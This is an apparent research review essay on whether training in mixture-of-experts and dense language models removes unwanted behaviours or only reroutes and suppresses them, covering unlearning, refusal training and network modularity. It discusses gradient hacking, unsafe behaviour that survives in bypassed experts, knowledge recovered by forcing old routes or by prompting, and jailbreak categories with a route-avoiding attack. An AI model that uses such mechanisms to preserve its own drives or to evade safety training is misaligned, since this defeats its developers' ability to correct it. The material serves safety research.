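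However, a parameter in this sense is a whole array of numbers. If the software keeps each expert in its own array, an idle expert's weights don't change. If it stacks a layer's experts into one array, using any one of them gives the whole array a gradient, with zeros for the idle experts, and weight decay shrinks them all. Developers who rely on idle experts staying unchanged therefore need to check how their training code stores them. Jin and colleagues include the handling of gradient buffers in Megatron, a popular training framework, among the choices that can change what experts learn.

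Tiny gradients can be worse than missing ones. In the collapsed layers that Jin and colleagues studied, √v fell far below the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, so ε dominated the denominator and suppressed the learning steps, while weight decay continued at full strength.

### Sparse tokens and dense batches

Even a single token in a batch gives its experts a gradient, and large batches send each expert far more than one. With 8 of 128 experts active per token and a balanced load, a batch of a million tokens sends

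1,000,000 × 8 / 128 = 62,500

tokens to each expert. Sparser designs do not change this much. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, list Kimi K3 as using 16 of 896 routed experts per token, which still gives each expert about 17,900 tokens from such a batch. Their breakdown of training costs has the same pattern: the main computation grows with the number of active parameters, but the optimiser's work grows with the total. Sparsity per token is not sparsity per update.

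A component can receive a gradient at every step without losing a learned behaviour. An expert on computer security might process 62,500 tokens of code with little in them that conflicts with refusals, and some of the changes will be too small to survive rounding. But Cᵢ is no longer exactly zero, and whether the behaviour survives depends on how much the gradients overlap, as it does in a dense model.

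Memory layers are a useful test because their lookups are so sparse, though a whole batch in Lin and colleagues' model touches between a thousand and a million entries. When they trained every entry that a batch touched, the model still suffered catastrophic forgetting on question answering and other standard tests. Sparse access was therefore not enough, and they also had to choose which entries to update. They suggest that some entries serve general purposes such as syntax.

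### The argument from credit assignment

Alignment researchers have a more general version of this view, which often comes up in discussions of gradient hacking, a hypothetical in which part of a network steers training to preserve itself. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, each in proportion to its local effect on the loss. If a drive raises the loss on some training input, the weights that compute it, feed it and read its output all contribute to the error, and gradient descent adjusts them all to reduce it. On this argument, no part of the network is protected from training if it influences the outputs used to compute the loss.

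Placing the drive inside an expert does little to protect it. Suppose a signal passes through a shared weight a = 1, an expert weight b = 2 and a later shared weight r = 1, and the target is 0. The output is 2 and the gradients are 4, 2 and 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step reduces the output to 0.96 × 1.98 × 0.96 ≈ 1.82. If a developer freezes the expert, the same step still reduces it to 1.84, so nearly all of the drop comes from changes to the two shared weights.

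This argument is convincing for drives that affect the training loss. A drive that stays inactive throughout later training has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent does not target its weights. Updates to shared components can still change how the drive behaves, but only as a side effect, and they may strengthen it as easily as weaken it. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect unrelated training to remove a dormant, unwanted drive.

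Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, so it can fail to make an improvement that requires several weights to change together. If the loss is 1 − pq and both weights are zero, raising p and q together would lower the loss, but raising either one alone has no effect, so both gradients are zero and neither weight moves. A drive could in principle persist because only a coordinated change would remove it, although noise in training tends to move the weights off such exact points.

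Top-k routing leaves a much more robust gap in what training updates, because an unselected expert gets no gradient. MoE models are therefore an exception to the rule that gradient descent updates every parameter, but only for experts that the relevant training inputs consistently fail to activate.

### How large the effects are likely to be

Defenders of sparse routing can accept that later training alters idle weights and shared components, yet doubt that the effects are large. Weight decay, for example, shrinks an idle weight by only 0.1% over a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1. Changes to shared components may also be fairly harmless unless they are in the directions to which the old behaviour is most sensitive, although this could plausibly happen in attention.

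Routing changes may also matter less than their number suggests. Zheng and colleagues observe that the likelihood of a whole response does not fluctuate drastically, even when the likelihoods of single tokens do. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) attributes this to averaging over a long response, which dampens the drastic changes in probability that can occur when tokens switch experts. If 10 tokens in a 100-token reply halve in probability and the rest stay the same, the geometric mean falls by only 7%. This is reassuring about fluency but much less so about refusals, because if the opening token of a refusal is one of those ten, the model has become half as likely to start refusing.

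The best objection to this view is that fine-tuning on narrow data could leave many experts almost unused. On text about a single hazardous subject, Zhuang and colleagues found that about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite handled most of the tokens. The other experts could still receive some training, however. If nine experts took 80% of the selections in a batch of 10,000 tokens, with six selections per token, the other 55 would still average about 220 tokens each. Some would receive far fewer, and a learned behaviour that depended on those experts would have real protection from changes to its own weights. But its inputs would still pass through attention layers that had trained on every token in the batch.

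When a behaviour weakens, swapping old weights back in could show which parts are responsible. If the damage lies in the shared components, restoring their old weights while keeping the newly trained experts should bring the behaviour back. If it lies in experts that both kinds of input use, restoring those experts should work better. *MiMo-V2.6* reports a similar test that restored only the router, but it measured the effect on expert loads. A test of a drive would have to measure the model's behaviour in the situations that trigger it.

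## The view that training bypasses unwanted behaviours instead of removing them

A third view concerns training that targets an unwanted behaviour directly, rather than training on something else. It holds that in an MoE model, such training may barely change the weights behind the behaviour, even though it penalises the behaviour on the inputs that trigger it. For example, if a model answers requests for malware, safety training raises the loss on those answers. Training can then lower the loss by changing the expert that produces the answers, but also by sending the requests to other experts. In the second case, the original expert keeps its weights and only stops receiving those requests. The unwanted behaviour could then survive the training meant to remove it, and return if the model sent such requests to that expert again.

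### Why rerouting can be the easier solution

Suppose two experts process a malware request. One pushes toward an unsafe answer with an output of u = 4, and the other has an output of 0. The router gives the unsafe expert a share of p = 0.5, so the layer's output is

y = p · u = 2

The target is 0 and the loss is half the squared error. To keep things simple, let training change only the unsafe expert's output u and its routing score s, which sets p through a softmax. The gradients are

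gradient for u = p · y = 1

gradient for s = p(1 − p) · u · y = 2

With a learning rate of 0.1, the change in the score alone would lower y to 1.80, while the change in the expert alone would lower it to 1.95. The router's relative effect then grows, because the expert's gradient shrinks along with its share. If training continues in small steps until p = 0.1, y falls by 84% to 0.31, but u is still about 3.1 and the expert's gradient is 3% of its initial value. If another expert then overtakes it in the ranking, top-k selection drops the weakened expert and its gradient becomes zero, so it keeps 78% of its original strength.

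This outcome isn't inevitable. The gradient for s is (1 − p)u times the gradient for u, so the expert would have received the larger gradient if u had started at 1. A real expert also has many weights that can each move a little. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) nonetheless argue that the router is easier to change, because a single linear map controls every expert in a layer. They also observed larger gradients for routers than for expert weights. But they trained with AdamW, which largely evens out differences in gradient size, so this observation is only suggestive.

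Rerouting also requires a suitable expert to route to. A model that refuses a plainly worded request but answers a disguised version already has experts that can support a refusal, so training only has to route the disguised version to them. When the aim is to remove knowledge, training can route to any expert that lacks it. A drive with no ready substitute would presumably be harder to bypass.

### Restoring the old routes after safety training

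The main evidence comes from Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They studied three models with very different numbers of experts per layer: OLMoE with 64, Qwen3-30B-A3B with 128 and Mixtral-8x7B with 8. To find the experts tied to unsafe answers, they paired harmful requests that a model refused with adversarial rewordings of the same requests that it answered. Each expert then received a score:

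score = share of answered prompts that activate it − share of refused prompts that activate it

An expert that runs on 30% of the answered prompts and 10% of the refused ones scores 0.2. Liang and colleagues classed roughly the top 10–15% of experts in each layer as critical to safety.

They compared two ways of teaching the model to refuse, ordinary fine-tuning of every weight and their own method, which alternated between two phases for three rounds. The first phase froze the router and trained only the high-scoring experts to refuse. The second froze the experts and trained the router to send adversarial prompts along the same routes as the plain versions of those prompts.

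After training, Liang and colleagues forced the models to read each adversarial prompt using the experts that the original model had selected when reading it. The models then generated their answers normally. If training had repaired the experts, the answers should have been safe even with the original selections. The table gives the share of OLMoE's responses that another language model judged harmless.

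| Adversarial prompts | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routes | Expert training | Expert training, old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Nested stories | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasive rewording | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

On OLMoE, restoring the old routes removed 73%, 51% and 59% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On Mixtral, harmlessness fell by about 0.4 in the same test. Much of the apparent safety therefore depended on the new routes. But a quarter to a half of the improvement on OLMoE remained, so full fine-tuning must also have changed how the model behaves when it uses the old routes. Liang and colleagues accept that full fine-tuning repaired the experts to some extent.

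The comparison with expert training is imperfect because that method includes a phase that keeps routing close to the original. Its routing on adversarial prompts had diverged only a fifth to a ninth as much as under full fine-tuning, so forcing the old routes changed much less in that model. In the fully fine-tuned model, forcing them also combined experts and inputs that had not been trained together, which could damage a new behaviour even if every expert had improved. Forcing an equally large but random change in routing would show how much of the collapse comes from disruption alone.

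After full fine-tuning, adversarial prompts activated the high-scoring experts only 15–18% less often than before, which also suggests a more modest bypass than the phrase "sending inputs elsewhere" implies. Either a few decisive tokens were routed to different experts, or small routing changes across many layers added up.

### Evidence from unlearning

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. It is a useful test of this view because the targeted knowledge is easy to measure. Many unlearning experiments use four-option questions about hazardous subjects, so guessing scores about 25%.

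Zhuang and colleagues were the first to suggest that MoE models bypass unwanted knowledge during unlearning by switching to other experts instead of removing it. Their finding that expert selections shift even with frozen routers matters for this view because they measured it on the text that the model was supposed to forget. They also describe how, once the router picks replacement experts, unlearning is applied to experts that never held the unwanted knowledge, which damages their other abilities. Training only the experts harmed Qwen1.5-MoE almost as much as training only the routers had, reducing its accuracy to 25.4% on hazardous questions and 32.4% on general ones.

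Their remedy, SEUF, finds the expert with the highest average routing score on the unwanted text and trains only that expert and its router. An extra loss penalises the router for sending the text away from that expert. When a simple method that raises the loss on unwanted text was applied to Qwen1.5-MoE, general accuracy was 50.1% with SEUF and 33.9% without it, while accuracy on hazardous questions was almost the same. This fits the shortcut explanation, but SEUF also updates only 0.06% of the model's weights, which might preserve general knowledge whether or not routing matters.

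Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They measured routing stability, which compares the experts that a layer selects for the same input before and after training:

stability = number selected both times / number selected at least once

Four standard unlearning methods reduced routing stability to between 0.21 and 0.45 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. In a layer that selects eight experts, 0.21 means about five of the eight have changed. GRIP corrects this by removing the part of each router update that would alter an expert's score on retained inputs that already use it. It also limits increases in the expert's score on other retained inputs, so that the expert doesn't displace one already in use. With GRIP, stability rose to at least 0.94, and general accuracy with one of the four methods rose from 35% to 65%. Freezing the router instead gave a stability of only 0.57 and general accuracy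 of 32%, because the inputs to each router kept changing.

These stability figures come from data that the model was supposed to retain. They show that unlearning disrupts the routing of unrelated material, but they don't show that the unwanted knowledge survives in abandoned experts. To test whether it does, Zhu and colleagues took hazardous questions whose routing had changed and forced the unlearned model to use the original experts. Accuracy rose from 26% to 37% after standard unlearning, from 25% to 33% after SEUF, and from 24% to 27% after GRIP.

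A model would score 37% if it knew 16% of the answers and guessed the rest, so some knowledge survived, but not much. The test left out questions whose routing had stayed the same. Another of their experiments suggests that rerouting isn't necessary for forgetting. When they constrained the routes of the unwanted material instead of the retained material, accuracy on hazardous questions still fell to 26%, the same as with no constraint.

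Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, describe a related problem that is easy to confuse with bypass. Their method is called TRACE, a name it shares with an unrelated benchmark for continual learning. They split the gradient that expert i receives into a part that promotes forgetting and a part that protects retained knowledge:

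gradient = −fᵢ · Fᵢ + λ · rᵢ · Rᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of unwanted tokens that use the expert, and Fᵢ is the average gradient of the loss on those tokens. rᵢ and Rᵢ are the same quantities for retained tokens, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. If an expert processes 30% of the unwanted tokens but only 2% of the retained ones, routing alone gives the forgetting term fifteen times the weight of the retention term. Such an expert can change too much. The formula also shows how bypass can happen. If training drives fᵢ to zero, the forgetting term disappears, whatever the expert still contains.

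TRACE trains only the experts that unwanted tokens use unusually often, and gives more weight to retained tokens that pass through them. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it reduced average accuracy on hazardous questions to 27.1% and kept general accuracy at 58.2%, close to the original 59.5%. Applying the same forgetting objective to the whole model reduced hazardous accuracy to 25.6%, but general accuracy fell to 23.0%. Most of the gain in general accuracy came from choosing which experts to train. Targeted training can therefore act on the experts that unwanted tokens use heavily, although accuracy alone doesn't show whether it erased the knowledge or only suppressed it.

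### Whole behaviours, fragments and copies

The view is most worrying if the abandoned expert contains a complete behaviour that could resume, but the evidence for this is weak. For each type of adversarial prompt, Liang and colleagues selected between 234 and 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts over the course of training, and 86–96% of them were in the first four of its 16 layers. When they instead ranked experts by average score over all batches, the selected experts were spread almost evenly through the model. The score also measures only how often an expert runs, so an expert in an early layer that responds to strange wording would score highly even if it contributed nothing to the harmful content of the answer.

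Liang and colleagues ran two further tests to show that they had found the right experts. In the first, they took the model trained with their method and returned the selected experts to their original weights. Harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31, but only to 0.92 when they did the same to an equal number of random experts. This test is less informative than the second, because their method had trained only selected experts, so restoring them was bound to undo most of the training. In the second test, they transplanted the repaired experts into the original model. Harmlessness rose from 0.10 to 0.74, so most of the repair worked without any change to the router or attention.

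However, fixing unsafe behaviour by training certain experts doesn't prove that the behaviour was located in them. When Liang and colleagues applied the same procedure to randomly chosen experts, the model also became highly safe on the type of prompt it trained on. But it refused harmless questions much more often, by 22 to 72 percentage points, than when they trained the selected experts. They take this as further evidence of routing shortcuts. Another explanation is that the experts' outputs are added together, so almost any expert can outweigh the rest if its output strongly favours refusal.

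Unlearning experiments also suggest that behaviour is spread across experts. Zhu and colleagues kept GRIP's constraint on the router in place and compared training a single expert with training all the active ones. Forcing the old routes recovered 7 points of accuracy when only one expert had been trained and 3 points when all the active ones had, so the single expert evidently held only part of the knowledge.

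Personas resemble drives more than facts do, because they involve a consistent manner and attitude. In *From Facts to Personas*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three LoRA experts per layer to dense models, trained the models to play 15 roles, and then tried to remove two of the roles. In the standard version, the roles all used the experts in much the same way, and forcing the model to use any one expert barely changed how closely its responses matched the reference answers. The experts had learned overlapping copies, so sending a role's inputs to a different expert would not have suppressed the role. Zeng and colleagues could separate the experts by adding training terms that rewarded different routing for different roles and penalised similar expert weights. This setup is a poor model of a large MoE system because it has so few experts and all of them contribute to every token,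 but it shows that experts don't automatically divide behaviours between them.

Some of a behaviour may also be in components that the router can't avoid, such as shared experts. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) examined four models with shared experts and found that neurons relevant to safety were 63–89% as dense in those experts as in the routed ones. Training small adapters on the shared experts alone reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60%. The three models that Liang and colleagues tested have no shared experts, so their results may overstate how much safety depends on routing in models that have them.

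### Whether the old route comes back

Researchers can test what a model's old experts can still do by forcing the model to use them, but ordinary users cannot. A bypassed behaviour therefore matters in practice only if a new prompt or later training run makes the model use those experts again. Routing drift might do this by accident, just as it might cause a loss of refusals.

The prompt tests by Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring whether suppressed knowledge returns without direct intervention. They gave unlearned models hazardous questions with a few added examples, or in an unusual style, and left the router alone. After standard unlearning, accuracy rose from 26% to 38% with the examples and 37% with the change of style. This average gain of 11.5 points was about the same as the gain from forcing the model to use its old experts. The average gain from the prompts was 8.5 points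 for SEUF, 4.5 for GRIP and 2.5 for a dense model. So suppressed knowledge can return through prompting alone, and more of it returned in the MoE models than in the dense one. They didn't report which experts were selected for these prompts, so the knowledge may have come back along the old routes or along new ones. The dense model also differs from the MoE models in ways other than lacking a router.

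Safety training gave a different result. After full fine-tuning against altered text alone, OLMoE responded harmlessly to 100% of the nested stories and 98% of the persuasive prompts, neither of which was in its training. Forcing the old routes could still revive the unsafe behaviour. The model also refused 72% of harmless but sensitive questions, and its score on school mathematics fell from 0.62 to 0.19. It may be safe on new prompts mainly because it refuses so many requests, so the result is weak evidence about a well-balanced model.

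Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the model's weights and searches for prompts that get a harmful answer while avoiding the high-scoring experts. The attack worked 60% of the time after full fine-tuning and 12% of the time after their own method. Since the search steered away from the high-scoring experts, its success suggests that the model had other ways to produce unsafe answers, and is not evidence that those experts resumed their old role. This is a problem for any account that ties the behaviour to a small set of experts.

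### Suppression in dense models

In dense models, which have no router, training can also suppress behaviours without removing them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines GPT-2, a small dense language model, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO) to stop it producing toxic text. DPO trains a model to favour one response over another. The researchers first identified weight vectors in the feed-forward layers that promote toxic words. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, and they could still produce toxic text if activated. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, but many small changes together prevented toxic outputs.

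A dense version of bypass, in which earlier layers stop activating the toxic vectors, explains only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) took several models from before DPO and set the activity of their toxic neurons to the levels found after it. Depending on the model, this reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, so most of the reduction came from changes elsewhere.

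Suppression without removal is thus a general problem, and sparse routing adds a particular way for it to happen. Sparsity might make the suppressed behaviour last longer, because a fully bypassed expert would be protected from later training, unlike suppressed weights in a dense model. But OLMoE's high-scoring experts kept more than four-fifths of their traffic on adversarial prompts, and would presumably also receive tokens from ordinary text. So in the one safety experiment that measured their use, the experts were still active, and later training would have continued to change them.

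## Whether dense networks divide into separate parts by themselves

All three views depend on how far a behaviour has its own weights. If refusals and recipes rely on the same weights, there is little for an idle expert to protect or for a router to bypass. In an MoE model, the designers set the boundaries between experts before training. A dense model starts without such boundaries, but training might create them. Whether it does also matters for MoE models, because their attention layers and other shared components are dense.

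*Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) notes that modularity has no universally agreed definition. In studies from 2020 to 2022, researchers used small networks trained on images or arithmetic. Some looked for groups of strongly connected units, and others tested what particular weights do. Since 2025, researchers have asked similar questions about language models.

### Clusters in the weight graph

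Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measure structural modularity by treating a network as a graph. Each unit is a node. Each weight between units in neighbouring layers is an edge, and its strength is the weight's absolute value. For any division of the units into k clusters, X₁ to X_k, the normalised cut is

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the strength of every edge attached to each unit in the cluster, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice. Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to units outside it.

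Take two units, a and b, that feed two others, c and d. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 3, and the weights from a to d and from b to c are 1. Each unit's edges add up to 4, so the clusters {a, c} and {b, d} each have a volume of 8. The two edges that cross between the clusters have a total strength of 2, so

n-cut = 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5

Dividing by two clusters gives 0.25, which means that a quarter of the connection strength crosses the boundary.

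A network with a thousand units has too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which approximates a good division. If A is the table of edge strengths and D is a diagonal matrix of each unit's total edge strength, the method computes the eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A). The k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give every unit k coordinates. Strongly connected units tend to have similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm groups units whose coordinates are close together.

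Some clustering appears whenever weights are uneven, so the n-cut needs a baseline. Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer and repeat the calculation. In the four-unit network, the weights are two 3s and two 1s, which can be arranged in six ways. The lowest n-cut is 0.5 for two of these arrangements and about 1.07 for the other four. A third of the arrangements are as clustered as the original, so its n-cut would not be evidence that training had organised the network. In larger networks, the n-cuts of the shuffled versions fall within a narrow range, and a trained network's n-cut can fall outside it.

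### Results from small image classifiers

The first results appeared in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper replaced. The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They trained some with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then pruned 90% of the weights, divided each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 shuffled versions of itself.

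| Dataset | Dropout | Networks more clustered than all 320 shuffles | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Most conditions showed statistically clear clusters, but the differences from shuffled networks were small. For Fashion-MNIST without dropout, about 47% of a cluster's connection strength led outside it, compared with 50% in the shuffled networks. Even in the most clustered condition, the figure was 43%. The paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than all their shuffled versions. However, these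 networks classified only about 42% of test images correctly, so they may be a poor guide to networks that have learned their task well.

The 2021 paper used twelve clusters and a wider range of networks, and its results were also mixed. Six large image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled versions of their weights. But in small convolutional networks, pruning did not make the weights more clustered than their shuffled versions. A mid-sized convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 passed the test reliably only with both pruning and dropout.

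In one of its experiments, each input showed two images side by side, and the right answer was the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. A network could process each image separately and combine the results at the end. Filan and colleagues compared these networks with others trained on pairs of images from the same class. The networks that had to add were more clustered relative to their shuffles, but their n-cuts were no lower, which means they had no less connection strength between clusters.

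### Why a cluster does not show insulation

The n-cut depends only on the sizes of the weights, but insulation also depends on their signs and on the inputs the network receives.

Even completely separate clusters don't protect a behaviour when later training changes weights in the cluster it uses. Suppose the four-unit network keeps its two weights of 3 and loses the other two. No edge crosses between {a, c} and {b, d}, so the n-cut is zero. A behaviour has the input (1, 0), which activates only a, and later training uses the input (1, 1), which activates both a and b. Both inputs therefore use the cluster {a, c}. If c's output is wrong on the new input, training changes the weight from a to c, which also changes the behaviour's output.

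The opposite can happen too. Suppose that c receives a + b and d receives a − b. All four weights have a size of 1, so every shuffle has the same n-cut as the original, and half the connection strength crosses even the best boundary. Yet the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have zero overlap:

x · x′ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

With plain gradient steps, training one behaviour therefore does not affect the other in this layer. But because both behaviours use all the same units and weights, a search for clusters would find none.

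Another result in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* makes it hard to interpret clusters as functions. The researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, none of 20 networks was more clustered than all its shuffles after ordinary training, and only 4 of 20 were after training 50 times as long. Networks trained on only 3,000 images memorised them, and each of these ten networks was more clustered than all its shuffles, with the same average n-cut as the Fashion-MNIST networks. Clustering therefore seems to be a by-product of learning. Random labels have no obvious subtasks, so these clusters can hardly correspond to meaningful subtasks.

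### Switching off weights to find their function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested functions directly. They argued for examining weights rather than units, because one unit can carry signals for several separate computations. Their method freezes the weights of a trained network, gives each weight an on–off switch, and trains the switches on one subtask, with a penalty for each weight left on. The weights that stay on are the module for that subtask. Inverting the switches removes the module and shows what the network can do without it.

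Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses weights if it performs the same function with the same weights each time. To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, with an extra input specifying the operation. The two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers and fewer in the hidden layers. They took this as evidence of some bias toward specialisation, but warned that the separation might be too weak to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

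To test reuse, researchers trained networks on two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each. A simple feed-forward network learned addition separately for each pair. Using only the weights selected for the first addition, it had 1% accuracy on the second. Removing those weights instead cut its accuracy to 20% on the first addition but left it at 94% on the second.

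Csordás and colleagues concluded that whether functions share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. If this also holds for language models, refusals and recipes would tend to share weights despite having little in common, because they use the same token embeddings and output layer. It would also mean that a single habit that appears in different contexts might exist in several copies, so later training could weaken one and leave the others intact.

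They also found weights that mattered mainly to one class of image. After they removed the weights that a CIFAR-10 network needed only for aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. Performance on the other classes fell only slightly. This is fairly good evidence of functional modularity in a dense network, but the experiment did not test whether training on the other classes would change the aeroplane weights.

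### Two modules with a few connections between them

If training produces only weak clusters, designers could impose stronger ones. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two modules of 100 units each. Each module received its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

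They varied p, the share of possible connections between the modules that were present. For two equal modules, a standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every connection exists and 0.5 when none does. They then measured functional specialisation in three ways: by retraining a small readout on each module, by learning weight masks, and by checking whether a module's activity changed when only the other digit did. Each result went into the same formula:

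specialisation = (own digit − other digit)/(own digit + other digit)

For example, a module whose readout identified its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time would score 0.5.

On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections existed. On the third, based on weight masks, it rose more gradually but was not substantial until Q reached about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, where about 18% of the connections exist, a network could have almost no functional specialisation. The dense image classifiers that Filan and colleagues studied were far less separated than a network at Q = 0.35.

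Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, looked for other conditions that affect specialisation. It was stronger when the two digits were statistically independent, when each module had its own input, and when units and connections were scarce. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each module was too small to recognise both. Specialisation also changed over time as the network processed an input. These are toy networks, but the results give little reason to expect specialisation in a dense language model, where every unit in a layer can draw on the same incoming vector and no module is limited to a few units.

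### Inputs and outputs give different clusters

Another way to find modules is to group units that behave alike, but the groups depend on how similarity is measured. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared two families of measures in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. Upstream measures treat two units as similar if they respond to the same changes in the input, and downstream measures do so if the units have similar effects on the output or the loss. Measures within each family usually agreed on which units belonged together, but there was little agreement between the families.

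Insulating a drive from later training requires both upstream and downstream separation. If the drive's units form an upstream cluster, other inputs may rarely activate them, which limits the gradients that reach their weights. But training could still change how later layers use their output. Units that form a downstream cluster might all promote refusals and still respond to recipes, in which case training on recipes could alter them.

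Dropout raised modularity scores in Lange and colleagues' experiments more than any other form of regularisation they tried, although they had expected it to spread functions out and lower modularity. It raised the scores by making groups of units behave as near-copies of each other, presumably so that one could replace another that was switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also be why dropout made the weights more clustered in the work of Filan and colleagues. If so, the lowest n-cuts in the table partly reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

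### Parts of language models

Recent studies find more functional organisation in language models than older results might suggest. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) traced the neurons involved in 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The models used overlapping neurons for tasks that depend on the same brain network in people, and distinct neurons for tasks that depend on different networks. This separation is coarse, and the overlap between related tasks implies that a drive would be most exposed to later training on material like its own.

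Finer divisions depend heavily on the method. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small dense model from Alibaba, into modules. The researchers choose the number of modules in advance. When they choose ten, one module is for writing, which splits into creative, formal and professional writing when they choose twenty. The groups make sense at both scales, so the results don't clearly show how many parts the network has. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025), which linked skills and datasets to model components, found communities that did not match predefined cognitive functions.

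*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides the closest evidence to a drive. The researchers identified a small set of weights involved in producing harmful answers and set them to zero. Several models then gave far fewer harmful answers under strong jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) and kept most of their general abilities. Removing the next most relevant weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have this effect. However, the set was not exclusive to harmful answers. The pruned models tended to refuse too much, including harmless requests for financial advice, which suggests that some of the removed weights normally make refusals less likely.

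### Networks with very few weights

In most networks, the same weight can take part in many circuits (sets of connected parts that together perform a task). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this sharing by training models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one in a thousand weights were non-zero. This differs from the sparsity of MoE models, whose weights are almost all non-zero.

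Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

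Even these circuits are connected to the rest of the network. The one that closes strings uses nine edges, but its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, and training on other code could change what the components compute by altering those edges. A circuit that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 edges. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are still spread across several nodes in harder tasks, though much less than in dense models.

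*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the basic finding, since a substantial fraction of the surviving weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so they are more useful for showing how separate circuits can be than for protecting behaviours in practice.

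### Splitting weights into components

The most direct test for dense language models looks for parts that need not correspond to particular units. In the earlier example where c receives a + b and d receives a − b, the weight matrix is the sum of two simple components, one that responds to the direction (1, 1) and one that responds to (1, −1). A graph of the weights does not show this division, but a method that searches for such components could find it. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be simple.

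Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of components:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Component c reads the direction v_c from its input and writes the direction u_c to its output. For each token, a second network estimates which components are necessary. Training then tests whether the model's output stays nearly the same when the other components are partly or wholly removed, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

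The model used about 10,000 components but only 205 for a typical token, or 2.1%. By this measure, a dense network is already sparse in its use of weights. If each token's components were chosen at random, two tokens would share only about four.

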